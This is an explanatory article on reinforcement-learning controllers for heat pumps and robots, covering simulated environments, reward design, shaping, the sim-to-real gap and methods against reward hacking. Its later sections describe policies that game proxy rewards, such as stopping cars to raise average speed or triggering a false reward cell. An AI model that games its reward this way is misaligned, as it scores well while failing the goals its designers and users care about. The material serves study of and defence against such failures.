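# Observations, rewards and sim-to-real transfer in learned control

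## What does an engineer specify when building a simulated environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score after each one. Engineers use it to produce controllers, which are programs that decide, every few minutes or every few milliseconds, how hard a heat pump should run, when a battery should charge or how much torque a robot's joint should apply. The program learns a policy, a rule that turns measurements into control actions. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, produces this policy by starting with a roughly random one and adjusting it over many attempts to increase the score.

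For most physical systems those attempts happen in a simulator, most obviously because it saves time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a family house in Madrid. Training took 200 episodes, each covering one heating season, 15 November to 15 March, with a decision every half hour, for a total of about 1.15 million decisions. At one heating season a year, the same training in the real house would have taken 200 years. Robots gain even more from simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, at a fraction of what it would cost to collect the same data on hardware.

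Training in a simulator is also safer. A policy improves only if the algorithm tries actions that may turn out badly. In a simulator, bad actions have no real consequences, as *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes about buildings. In an occupied house, a bad action can leave a bedroom cold, and a robot can damage itself or hurt somebody.

A detailed simulator is not strictly necessary. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a heat pump in an occupied Indiana house for a month with a controller that had never trained in a simulator. It first learned to imitate the house's existing controller from historical records, then kept learning while running the heat pump. They avoided a simulator because building an accurate one for every house brings back the engineering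 work that reinforcement learning was supposed to save. The occupants complained of discomfort three times. The controller still contained a small thermal model of the house, with parameters fitted to data, so somebody had to choose the model's physical structure.

### A heated room

That physics can be very simple. Take one room with a heat pump. Two numbers describe the room. Its thermal resistance $R$ is the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors that each kilowatt of steady heating can support, here 5 K/kW (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). Its thermal capacity $C$ is the heat needed to warm it by one degree, here 2 kWh/K. Lee, Pergantis and Kircher (2026), in *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing*, explain models of this kind by analogy with an electrical circuit: heat plays the part of charge, temperature the part of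 voltage, insulation acts as a resistor and the room as a capacitor. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the equation, which without sunshine and body heat reads

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + Q$$

where $T$ is the indoor temperature, $T_{\text{out}}$ the outdoor temperature and $Q$ the heat supplied, in kilowatts. Let it be 0 °C outdoors throughout. The heat pump delivers 3 units of heat per unit of electricity, a ratio that engineers call its coefficient of performance, and electricity costs €0.30/kWh.

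A computer has to advance the equation in steps. With steps of 15 minutes, so that $\Delta t$ = 0.25 hours, the update is

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \frac{\Delta t}{C}\left[\frac{T_{\text{out}} - T_t}{R} + Q_t\right] = 0.975\,T_t + 0.125\,Q_t$$

Holding the room at 20 °C takes 20/5 = 4 kW of heat, which requires 1.33 kW of electricity. That costs 10 cents per step, or €9.60 a day. With the heating off, a room at 20 °C cools to 0.975 × 20 = 19.5 °C in the first step.

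The half-degree drop is slightly too large, because the update assumes that heat escapes at its initial rate for the whole quarter of an hour, although the loss slows as the room cools. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) uses the exact solution, in which the factor 0.975 becomes $e^{-\Delta t/RC}$, and the room then loses 0.494 K in the first step. After eight hours without heating, the two versions differ by about 0.09 K. Nobody would notice the difference, but it is an error introduced by the programmer's choice of update. The fixed coefficient of performance is a cruder simplification, since a real heat pump becomes less efficient as the outside air gets colder. Aschidamini, Castiglio and Resener (2026), in *Optimal Coordination of Heat Pump Demand Flexibility and Battery Energy Storage*, also describe their houses by a resistance and a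 capacity, but let the coefficient vary from step to step.

### The training loop

To train a policy on this room, the engineer wraps the equation in a program that a learning algorithm can call. This program, the simulated environment, contains the model of the room and the code that handles everything passed between the room and the policy. Many such programs follow the conventions of Gymnasium, an open-source library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) present as the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym. The algorithm needs two commands. "Reset" puts the room in a starting condition, say 17 °C, and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action, advances the clock by one interval, and returns a new observation and a reward, which is the score for that interval.

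Suppose the first action is to run the heat pump at 1.5 kW. It delivers 4.5 kW of heat, and the update gives 17.14 °C. If the reward is the negative of the electricity bill, it is about −0.11. The policy receives the new temperature and outputs another action, and this repeats until the episode ends. The algorithm collects the records of these steps and changes the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely.

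The two commands rely on five functions, which Towers and colleagues define separately in an alternative version of the interface. One generates the starting state, and another computes the next state from the current state and the action. The other three produce the observation, calculate the reward and determine whether the episode is over. Only the next-state function contains the room's physics. The other four record the engineer's decisions about where training begins, what the policy observes, what is rewarded and when to stop.

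The engineer also specifies how each episode ends, which can change what the policy learns. Gymnasium distinguishes termination, where the task itself has ended, from truncation, where time has run out. The algorithm counts no future reward after a termination, but after a truncation it estimates what the policy would have gone on to earn. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car: if the race terminates at the finishing line, it does not matter that the car is about to crash just beyond it. In the heated room, suppose the reward also falls by 10 cents per hour for each degree the room is below 20 °C, and the policy can read a clock. If each episode lasts one day and terminates at midnight, the best-scoring policy will switch the heating off a little over two hours early, because heating after that would cost more than the penalties it would avoid before midnight. Truncating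 the episode instead removes this incentive, because the algorithm also counts the comfort that the heat would bring after midnight.

### States, observations and returns

This arrangement is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Aljalbout and colleagues define it with seven items. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition rule, which gives the next state from the present state and action; for the room, it is the update equation. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward function. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of possible observations, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the sensor model, which turns a state into an observation. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that is explained below. Towers and colleagues also list a distribution of starting states, which any working program needs.

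"Markov" means that the present state and action determine what happens next, or at least the odds of it. "Partially observable" means that the policy receives an observation rather than the full state. In the simple room the two are the same, because the outdoor temperature never changes and a perfect thermometer measures the indoor temperature, which is the whole state. But if the walls have their own temperature and no sensor, two rooms with the same air temperature can cool at different speeds, and the policy can't distinguish them from a single reading. In theory the policy should then act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, calculated from all past observations and actions. In practice, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, researchers often substitute a compact set of numbers extracted from the raw sensor data. Real sensors also drift, lag and fail, which makes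 it even harder for the engineer to choose the observations.

Training maximises the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the step just taken. More exactly, it maximises the expected return, because weather and sensor noise make the outcome of any one episode partly a matter of luck.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the policy is optimized. With 15-minute steps and $\gamma$ = 0.99, a euro saved 24 hours from now (96 steps) counts for 38 cents today. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, it counts for less than a hundredth of a cent. A common rule of thumb puts the planning horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 25 hours for $\gamma$ = 0.99 and two and a half hours for $\gamma$ = 0.9. The room loses heat on a time scale of $RC$ = 10 hours, so a policy with the shorter horizon will miss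 most of the benefit of heating early. The horizon also depends on the step length. An engineer who shortens the steps from 15 minutes to 5 without changing $\gamma$ cuts the horizon to a third, perhaps unintentionally.

### What the engineer writes by hand

Few engineers write a whole-building simulator from scratch. Manjavacas and colleagues used an established one, EnergyPlus, and connected it to the learning algorithm with an existing package called Sinergym. They still had to describe the house in EnergyPlus, including its geometry, materials, heating circuits and occupancy, and write the rest of the specification themselves.

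| Item | Heated room | House in Manjavacas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an episode | An indoor temperature, say 17 °C | Start of the heating season, with weather that differs from episode to episode |
| Observations | One thermometer reading | Indoor temperatures and humidity, outdoor weather, time and date |
| Actions | Electrical power of the heat pump | Temperature of the heating water (25 to 45 °C) and a valve opening for each circuit |
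| Next state | One line of arithmetic | EnergyPlus model of the house |
| Reward | Electricity cost, with a minus sign | Weighted penalty for power use and for temperatures outside the comfort range |
| Step length | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Length of an episode | One day, say | One heating season |

Manjavacas and colleagues chose half-hour time steps after testing several intervals, because a step has to be long enough for an action's effect to appear in the observations and because frequent switching wears out a heat pump's compressor. They added random noise to the weather and had simulated occupants change the thermostat at random, to keep the policy from overfitting to one winter.

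*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) distinguishes the environment, which consists of the states, actions and transitions, from the task, which consists of the reward and starting states. One environment can support any number of tasks, so getting the physics right does not by itself determine what the controller will learn. Two engineers could use the same room equation with different rewards and get one controller that holds 20 °C around the clock and another that lets the room go cold every night.

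Engineers also have little settled practice to follow. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (2024) examined research that applies reinforcement learning to a standard electricity grid problem, finding the cheapest way to run the network within its technical limits. It found that the studies differed strongly in their observations, rewards, definitions of an episode and training data. A year later, *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) still called environment design underexplored.

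### The reality gap and the performance gap

The worry that success in simulation might not carry over to real robots is older than any of these tools. It took shape in evolutionary robotics, where researchers bred control programs by random variation and selection. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Three years later, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, reported a more hopeful result for one small wheeled robot. Its behaviour carried over well, and best when the noise in the simulation matched the noise they had measured on the robot.

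Researchers now separate two things that "the gap" can mean. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real one $\mathcal{M}_r$. Aljalbout and colleagues divide it mainly into a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(\mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}(\cdot\,|\,s,a)\big)\big]$$

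$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(\mathcal{O}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,\mathcal{O}_{\text{real}}(\cdot\,|\,s)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is any measure of how far apart two predictions are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over situations that arise in the real system. Together they give the average difference between how the simulator and the real system would continue from the same situation. The causes of this difference range from wrong parameters to worn parts.

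The performance gap belongs to one particular policy $\pi$. It is the difference between the expected returns $J$ that this policy earns in the two environments:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) \right|$$

Suppose the heated room loses heat faster than the engineer believed, with a thermal resistance of 4 K/kW instead of 5. Starting from 20 °C with the heating off, the simulator predicts 19.5 °C after one step, but the real room reaches 19.375 °C. That 0.125 °C error is part of the reality gap, whichever policy is running.

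We can score three policies by the electricity bill alone, with $\gamma$ = 0.99. The first measures the temperature and holds it at exactly 20 °C. It costs 10 cents per step in simulation and 12.5 cents in reality, so its return drops from −10 to −12.5, a performance gap of 2.5. The second never switches the heating on, so it costs nothing in either place and has no gap. The third supplies a constant 4 kW of heat regardless of the temperature. Its bill is the same in both places, so it has no gap either, even though the real room settles at 16 °C.

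An engineer wants a high return on the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues define the objective of transfer as minimizing the performance gap, but a small gap is not enough, since a heat pump that stays off has no gap at all. A small gap is valuable because it makes the simulated result a fair forecast of the real one. They argue more convincingly that a simulator need not copy reality exactly, because a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer. However, the constant 4 kW policy looked tolerant only because the score left out room temperature.

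## How does the reward decide what the controller learns?

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return contains only what the engineer wrote into the reward formula. A goal that the engineer had in mind but left out has no influence at all. Most controllers serve several goals at once, such as comfort and a low bill, and engineers usually combine them in a weighted sum:

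$$r = -\,\text{energy cost} \;-\; w \times \text{discomfort}$$

The weight $w$ fixes how many euros a unit of discomfort is worth. The best policy reduces discomfort when the building can do so for less than that amount per unit, and accepts it when reducing it would cost more.

### The price of one degree

In the heated room, with 0 °C outdoors, each degree of indoor temperature takes 1/5 = 0.2 kW of heat. That is 0.067 kW of electricity, or €0.02 an hour. Suppose the reward also charges $w$ euros per hour for each degree below 20 °C. A room that settles $d$ degrees below 20 °C then costs, per hour,

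$$0.02\,(20-d) + w\,d = 0.40 + (w - 0.02)\,d$$

The sign of the bracket determines the best policy. If $w$ is below €0.02, each degree colder improves the score, so the best policy leaves the heating off. If $w$ is above €0.02, the best policy holds exactly 20 °C. No value of $w$ makes 18 °C the single best temperature.

A quadratic penalty, $w\,d^2$, is gentler because the first degree of cold adds little to it and each further degree adds more. Setting the derivative of $-0.02\,d + w\,d^2$ to zero gives a shortfall of $d = 0.02/(2w)$.

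| Penalty | Weight $w$ | Where the room settles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.019 | 0 °C |
| Linear | 0.021 | 20 °C |
| Quadratic | 0.002 | 15 °C |
| Quadratic | 0.01 | 19 °C |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 19.9 °C |

The quadratic penalty is easier to tune, but with it the temperature never quite reaches 20 °C, whatever the weight. An engineer who needs 20 °C has to start the penalty at a slightly higher temperature.

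A controller trained with the linear version holds 20 °C with no margin, so any disturbance missing from the simulator will push the real room below the limit. If the simulator includes random disturbances, the controller learns to keep a margin, because a degree too cold costs more than a degree too warm. The best policy still leaves the room below 20 °C for a fraction $0.02/w$ of the time, or a fifth of the time when the weight $w$ is €0.10.

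The break-even price also depends on the house and the tariff. In a leakier room, with a thermal resistance of 4 K/kW instead of 5, keeping the room one degree warmer costs €0.025 an hour. A linear weight of €0.022 would keep the first room at 20 °C but leave this one unheated.

The discount factor also changes the comfort weight above which heating is worthwhile. A kilowatt-hour of heat costs €0.10 immediately and warms the room by half a degree, which then fades by 2.5% per step. Most of the comfort comes over the following hours, so discounting reduces its value relative to the cost. Summing the discounted comfort gives a break-even weight of $0.8\,(1-0.975\gamma)$ euros per degree-hour, which is €0.020 without discounting, €0.028 for $\gamma$ = 0.99 and €0.098 for $\gamma$ = 0.9. With a weight of €0.05, the same reward formula therefore produces a warm room at $\gamma$ = 0.99 and an unheated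 one at $\gamma$ = 0.9.

### Penalties and constraints

An engineer who doesn't know the right price can state a limit instead. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward for one goal and adds a separate cost signal, with a budget $b$, for another:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ is the expected total or average of the cost signal. A common way to solve this problem is to turn the limit $b$ back into a penalty by maximising $J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - b)$. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ plays the same role as $w$, but the algorithm sets it. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the policy stayed within the limit.

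If the room's average squared shortfall may not exceed 0.25, the multiplier settles at 0.02 and the room at 19.5 °C, without anyone having to calculate the price of a degree. A limit on the plain average shortfall works less well. The multiplier then moves towards €0.02 per degree-hour, where every temperature scores the same. The best policy is to switch off the heating if the multiplier is slightly below that value, and to hold 20 °C if it is slightly above. Training can therefore swing between a cold room and a warm one, and meet the limit only on average over many versions of the policy.

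The limit can also allow behaviour the engineer did not intend. For example, a limit of half a degree on the average shortfall allows 18 °C for six hours every night. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes constrained learning as a more direct way to specify behaviour, with cost signals that are 1 when an unwanted event occurs and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a share of time, such as "below 19 °C in at most 1% of steps".

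Some limits are impossible to meet. At −15 °C outdoors, holding 20 °C takes 7 kW of heat, and a heat pump that delivers at most 6 kW can't do it. If the training weather is always this cold, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the electricity bill hardly affects what the controller learns. A fixed penalty avoids this because its weight on the shortfall stays the same.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. That is true, but the shift can be useful because a building manager can discuss a limit such as "1% of the time below 19 °C" and probably has no view on a penalty of €0.02 per degree-hour. Neither the constraint nor the penalty guarantees anything about a particular moment. A limit that must hold at every instant needs a safety filter, a separate mechanism that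 checks each action before the system carries it out.

### Rewards that guide learning

A reward can be correct and still be nearly impossible to learn from. If a bicycle-riding policy is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal, an early version that falls over after a few metres receives no reward. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a policy to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalise riding away from it. The policy rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away.

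The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move toward the goal also earns 3 points, a move forward gains 2 and a move back still costs 1, so stepping back and forth gains 1 point per round trip. With no discounting and no time limit, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal.

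The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay only for differences. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason is visible when the extra rewards are added up with their discounts:

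$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, and cancels. As $N$ grows, the first remaining term approaches zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In Klassen's row of positions, a potential that rises by 3 per position adds 3 points to a forward move and subtracts 3 from a backward one. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did originally.

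Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal policy in some environments. An engineer can still use another form safely, but only by knowing something about the particular environment.

The heating controller can also learn to repeat a cycle to collect a bonus. Suppose there is no discounting, the discomfort penalty is linear at €0.10 per degree-hour, well above the break-even price, and the reward includes a bonus for each degree the room warms up. Instead of holding 20 °C, the controller can switch the heating off for one step, let the room fall to 19.5 °C, and heat it back up in the next step. Each half-hour cycle saves €0.0025 of electricity, incurs a discomfort penalty of €0.0125 and earns the bonus for half a degree, so any bonus above €0.02 per degree gives cycling a higher reward than steady heating. A potential-based bonus removes this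 advantage by subtracting as much for cooling as it adds for warming.

The theorem's guarantee can fail when an episode ends. If the episode ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return and depends on what the policy did. For example, if a room-temperature controller is trained on episodes that end at midnight, a potential that rises with temperature gives the policy extra reward for a warm room at that time. Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state removes this effect.

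Several learning algorithms store a Q-value, an estimate of the future return, for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are raised by the potential. This kind of shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, which would make learning easy, but an engineer who knew those values would have little need for training. For a grid in which 80% of moves succeed, the slides describe a workable substitute, the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

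### Smoothness and effort

Many terms in a robot's reward are meant to change which policy is best, so they are not shaping in this sense. The usual examples are penalties on effort and on abrupt commands. A simulated motor doesn't heat up, wear out or shake its frame unless someone has modelled those effects. Without them, a policy that switches its motors between high and low thrust a hundred times a second may score as well as a smooth one. On a real machine, the same commands cause vibration and heat, and the motors may be unable to follow them. A penalty on changes in the command is a substitute for modelling these effects.

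*Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues, June 2026) trained a single policy to fly six-propeller drones (hexarotors) of very different shapes. The reward is a sum of bell-shaped terms of the form $\lambda_1 \exp(-\lambda_2 e^2)$, where $e$ is an error in position, heading, velocity or rotation. It also subtracts a multiple of the change in the motor command since the previous step and adds a bonus for flying steadily near the target.

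For the policy that was to fly real drones, they made the position, velocity and rotation terms more tolerant, changed the bonus and raised the penalty on command changes from 0.1 to 0.5 per unit. The change appears larger than their description of the result as "slightly smoother" implies. Compared with perfect hovering, a drone that hovers motionless 10 centimetres from its target, with the correct heading, loses about 10.6 points per step under the simulation reward and about 0.8 under the hardware reward. Most of the difference comes from the bonus, which falls steeply with distance in the simulation reward and barely at all in the hardware reward. Relative to the penalty for this position error, the penalty for an abrupt command became roughly 65 times as large.

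Konstantaropoulos and colleagues explain that the first reward encouraged the policy to correct small tracking errors aggressively, and they found the smoother version important for robust flight on hardware. The policy flew three real hexarotors without further training, with mean position errors of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.21 metres. The researchers also trained it with sensor noise and delayed measurements, so we can't tell from these flights how much of the success came from the reward.

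Tracking terms like these can also take the potential-based form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares the two forms for a walking humanoid robot, explains that a direct term rewards the robot at every instant for how well it is tracking, while a potential-based term rewards it for improvement. An engineer can make a term potential-based if its only purpose is to help learning, but a smoothness penalty that has to change the final behaviour must stay direct.

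### When a plausible reward is wrong

The flaw in the room's reward is easy to work out by hand. In larger systems, a flawed formula can look sensible and produce sensible behaviour for a long time. Researchers call the formula a proxy reward if it stands in for a true reward that the designer cares about but can't easily measure or write down. They call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

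Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic study of when this happens. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known flaws for four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained policies on the proxies and scored those policies on the true rewards. To vary how strongly the training could optimise, they changed the number of neural network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the task.

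In the traffic task, a learned policy drives some of the cars at a point where a side road joins a highway. The true reward includes commuting time, which the proxy replaces with average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to the other cars, but larger ones learned to stop on the side road and stay there. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down for merging cars, while the average commute got much longer because the stopped cars never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition, and tests of the small networks alone would have given no sign of this one.

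Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and four of those falls were sudden. The type of flaw seems to matter. True reward fell with one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, compared with four of the five that measured a different quantity or measured the right one in only part of the system. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the heated room shows that a wrong weight alone can be disastrous. Still, the pattern suggests checking what a reward measures before fine-tuning its weights.

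Policies that were more capable in other ways also got lower true scores. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score roughly constant and lowered the true one. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both scores and then lowered the true one.

The experimenter chooses the "true" reward as well as the proxy. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out political consequences. The larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward penalises restrictions that the public sees no reason for. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with the two swapped. Both experiments show that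 optimising one goal can damage another, but they don't show which goal a designer should have chosen.

A correct reward formula can still encourage the wrong behaviour if the measurement it uses is wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) models this by adding false sources of reward to three standard simulated robot tasks, to imitate faulty sensors or tampering. In a simpler grid task from the same paper, the policy receives a false 5 points whenever it presses a particular cell. It scores highest by pressing that cell repeatedly, which pushes a box in the wrong direction. A thermometer mounted just above a radiator would create the same kind of incentive in a building, because the policy could satisfy the comfort term by warming the thermometer rather than the room.

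### Staying close to a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues found that using a proxy that correlates closely with the true reward offers limited protection against reward hacking. In most of their cases, the two rewards were strongly and positively correlated, and reward hacking still occurred.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a designer judges a proxy by behaviour that already exists. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good measure. Training then produces behaviour that ordinary drivers never show, such as parking on the side road forever, and there the correlation no longer holds. They therefore define reasonable proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive in the situations that the base policy encounters.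 Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to maximise the proxy and charge for straying from familiar situations:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

$\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is its standard deviation under the base policy. The occupancy $\mu_\pi$ is how often policy $\pi$ reaches each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. The $\chi^2$ divergence compares two occupancies and grows very quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. If the base policy is a thermostat that always keeps a room between 19 and 21 °C, a policy that lets the room cool to 10 °C receives an infinite penalty. A better proxy, with $r$ closer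 to 1, needs a smaller penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this quantity, suitably scaled, is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If the bound is above zero, the new policy is certain to earn more true reward than the base policy, even though nobody has measured the true reward.

They tested the method on traffic, the pandemic, insulin, a small gardening task and a language model. For the first four, the table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

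| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with actions kept close to the base policy's | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, with occupancy kept close to the base policy's | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

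Training on the proxy alone was worse than doing nothing in all four tasks, and 25 times worse in traffic. Keeping the policy close in occupancy prevented this in all four. Keeping it close in actions, which is easier to calculate, brought no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks, because small differences in action add up. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each dose, its actions stay close, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

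The protection also limits how much the controller improves. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the occupancy method achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought. In the pandemic task it achieved about 11%, presumably because good policies there look very different from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which a designer who has only a proxy could not do.

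Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and propose a more cautious method. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation $r$ with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. An exact solution for the worst case turns this into an objective much like the earlier one:

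$$\max_\pi\; r\,J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

where the proxy now has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. In five tasks, with five training runs each, their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. They chose $r$ by the worst-case return, which requires no access to the true reward. The values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they concede that there is no principled way to pick the best one.

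Part of the improvement came simply from training an auxiliary neural network properly. Both methods use such a network to estimate the occupancies, and Liu and colleagues found that the original version had trained it too little. Proper training made the older method safer as well, because its policies then spent less time in situations that the base policy never reached. The evaluation leaves out trajectories that enter such situations and reports only how common they were, so it doesn't measure behavior where reward hacking is most likely.

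The approach is attractive for a building or a power plant because the old controller can usually serve as the base policy. It also keeps the new policy in the part of the simulator that engineers can check against operating records. However, the evidence so far comes from simulated tasks in which the experimenters knew the true reward.

### Rewards written by machines

Given the trouble with hand-written rewards, Ma and colleagues tested in *Eureka* (2023) whether a language model could write better ones. They gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and had it write several reward functions as code. The system trained a policy on each, returned the training statistics to GPT-4 and asked for improved versions. The resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. *DrEureka* (2024) extended the method to real robots.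 The language model was told to consider safety when it wrote the reward, and it also chose how widely to vary the simulator's physical parameters during training. One of the resulting policies enabled a four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

Another approach is to calculate the reward. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) develops methods for an expert to design rewards that speed up learning, either once at the start or repeatedly as the learner's policy changes. These methods assume that the expert already has the optimal policy and its values, which is reasonable when teaching a known skill but rules out using them to find a new one. Devidze therefore adds a method in which the learner adjusts its own rewards, partly with bonuses for exploration.

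Cheng et al. (2025) argue that automated searches for a reward function typically treat it as a black box, and so miss how its structure affects performance. In their method, an inner loop trains a policy on the current reward, while an outer loop builds the reward from simple blocks and improves it using gradients, which indicate how to change it. They developed the method mainly for reasoning tasks, and a heat pump would pose different problems.

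All of these methods still need somebody to define success. The outer loop selects rewards by a measure such as distance walked or tasks completed, and that measure can be a bad proxy too. A success measure is often easier to write than a full reward, because it only has to score a finished attempt and doesn't have to guide learning. But the search tries many reward functions and keeps whichever scores best, so it is more likely to exploit a flaw in the measure than a single training run is. If the measure for the heated room were the monthly bill, the search would select a reward that teaches the controller to leave the heating off.

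A search over rewards can also fail because the policy lacks the observations it needs. For example, if a policy can't tell a cold wall from a warm one, no penalty on cold walls will teach it to preheat them. Automated searches that changed only the reward, or only the observations, have failed outright on tasks that a joint search could solve.

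## What should the controller be allowed to observe?

A policy can respond only to differences that appear in its observations. An observation $o_t$ is fully sufficient if it has the Markov property, meaning that nothing from the past would improve a prediction of what comes next:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots)$$

One exact temperature reading passes this test in the heated room. The angle alone fails for a swinging pendulum because it doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving.

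Choosing good actions can take less information than predicting the future. In *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Keramati and Brunskill (2019) look for the smallest set of observations that still allows the best decisions. In one of their tests, a small maze, some cells in the centre and on the left side produce the same observation even though their best moves differ. Splitting that observation in two was enough for their algorithm to find the best policy.

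If situations that need different actions produce the same observations, the policy has to treat them the same way. Training then settles on whichever response scores best on average, even if it works badly in some of them.

### Missing targets, missing people and delayed commands

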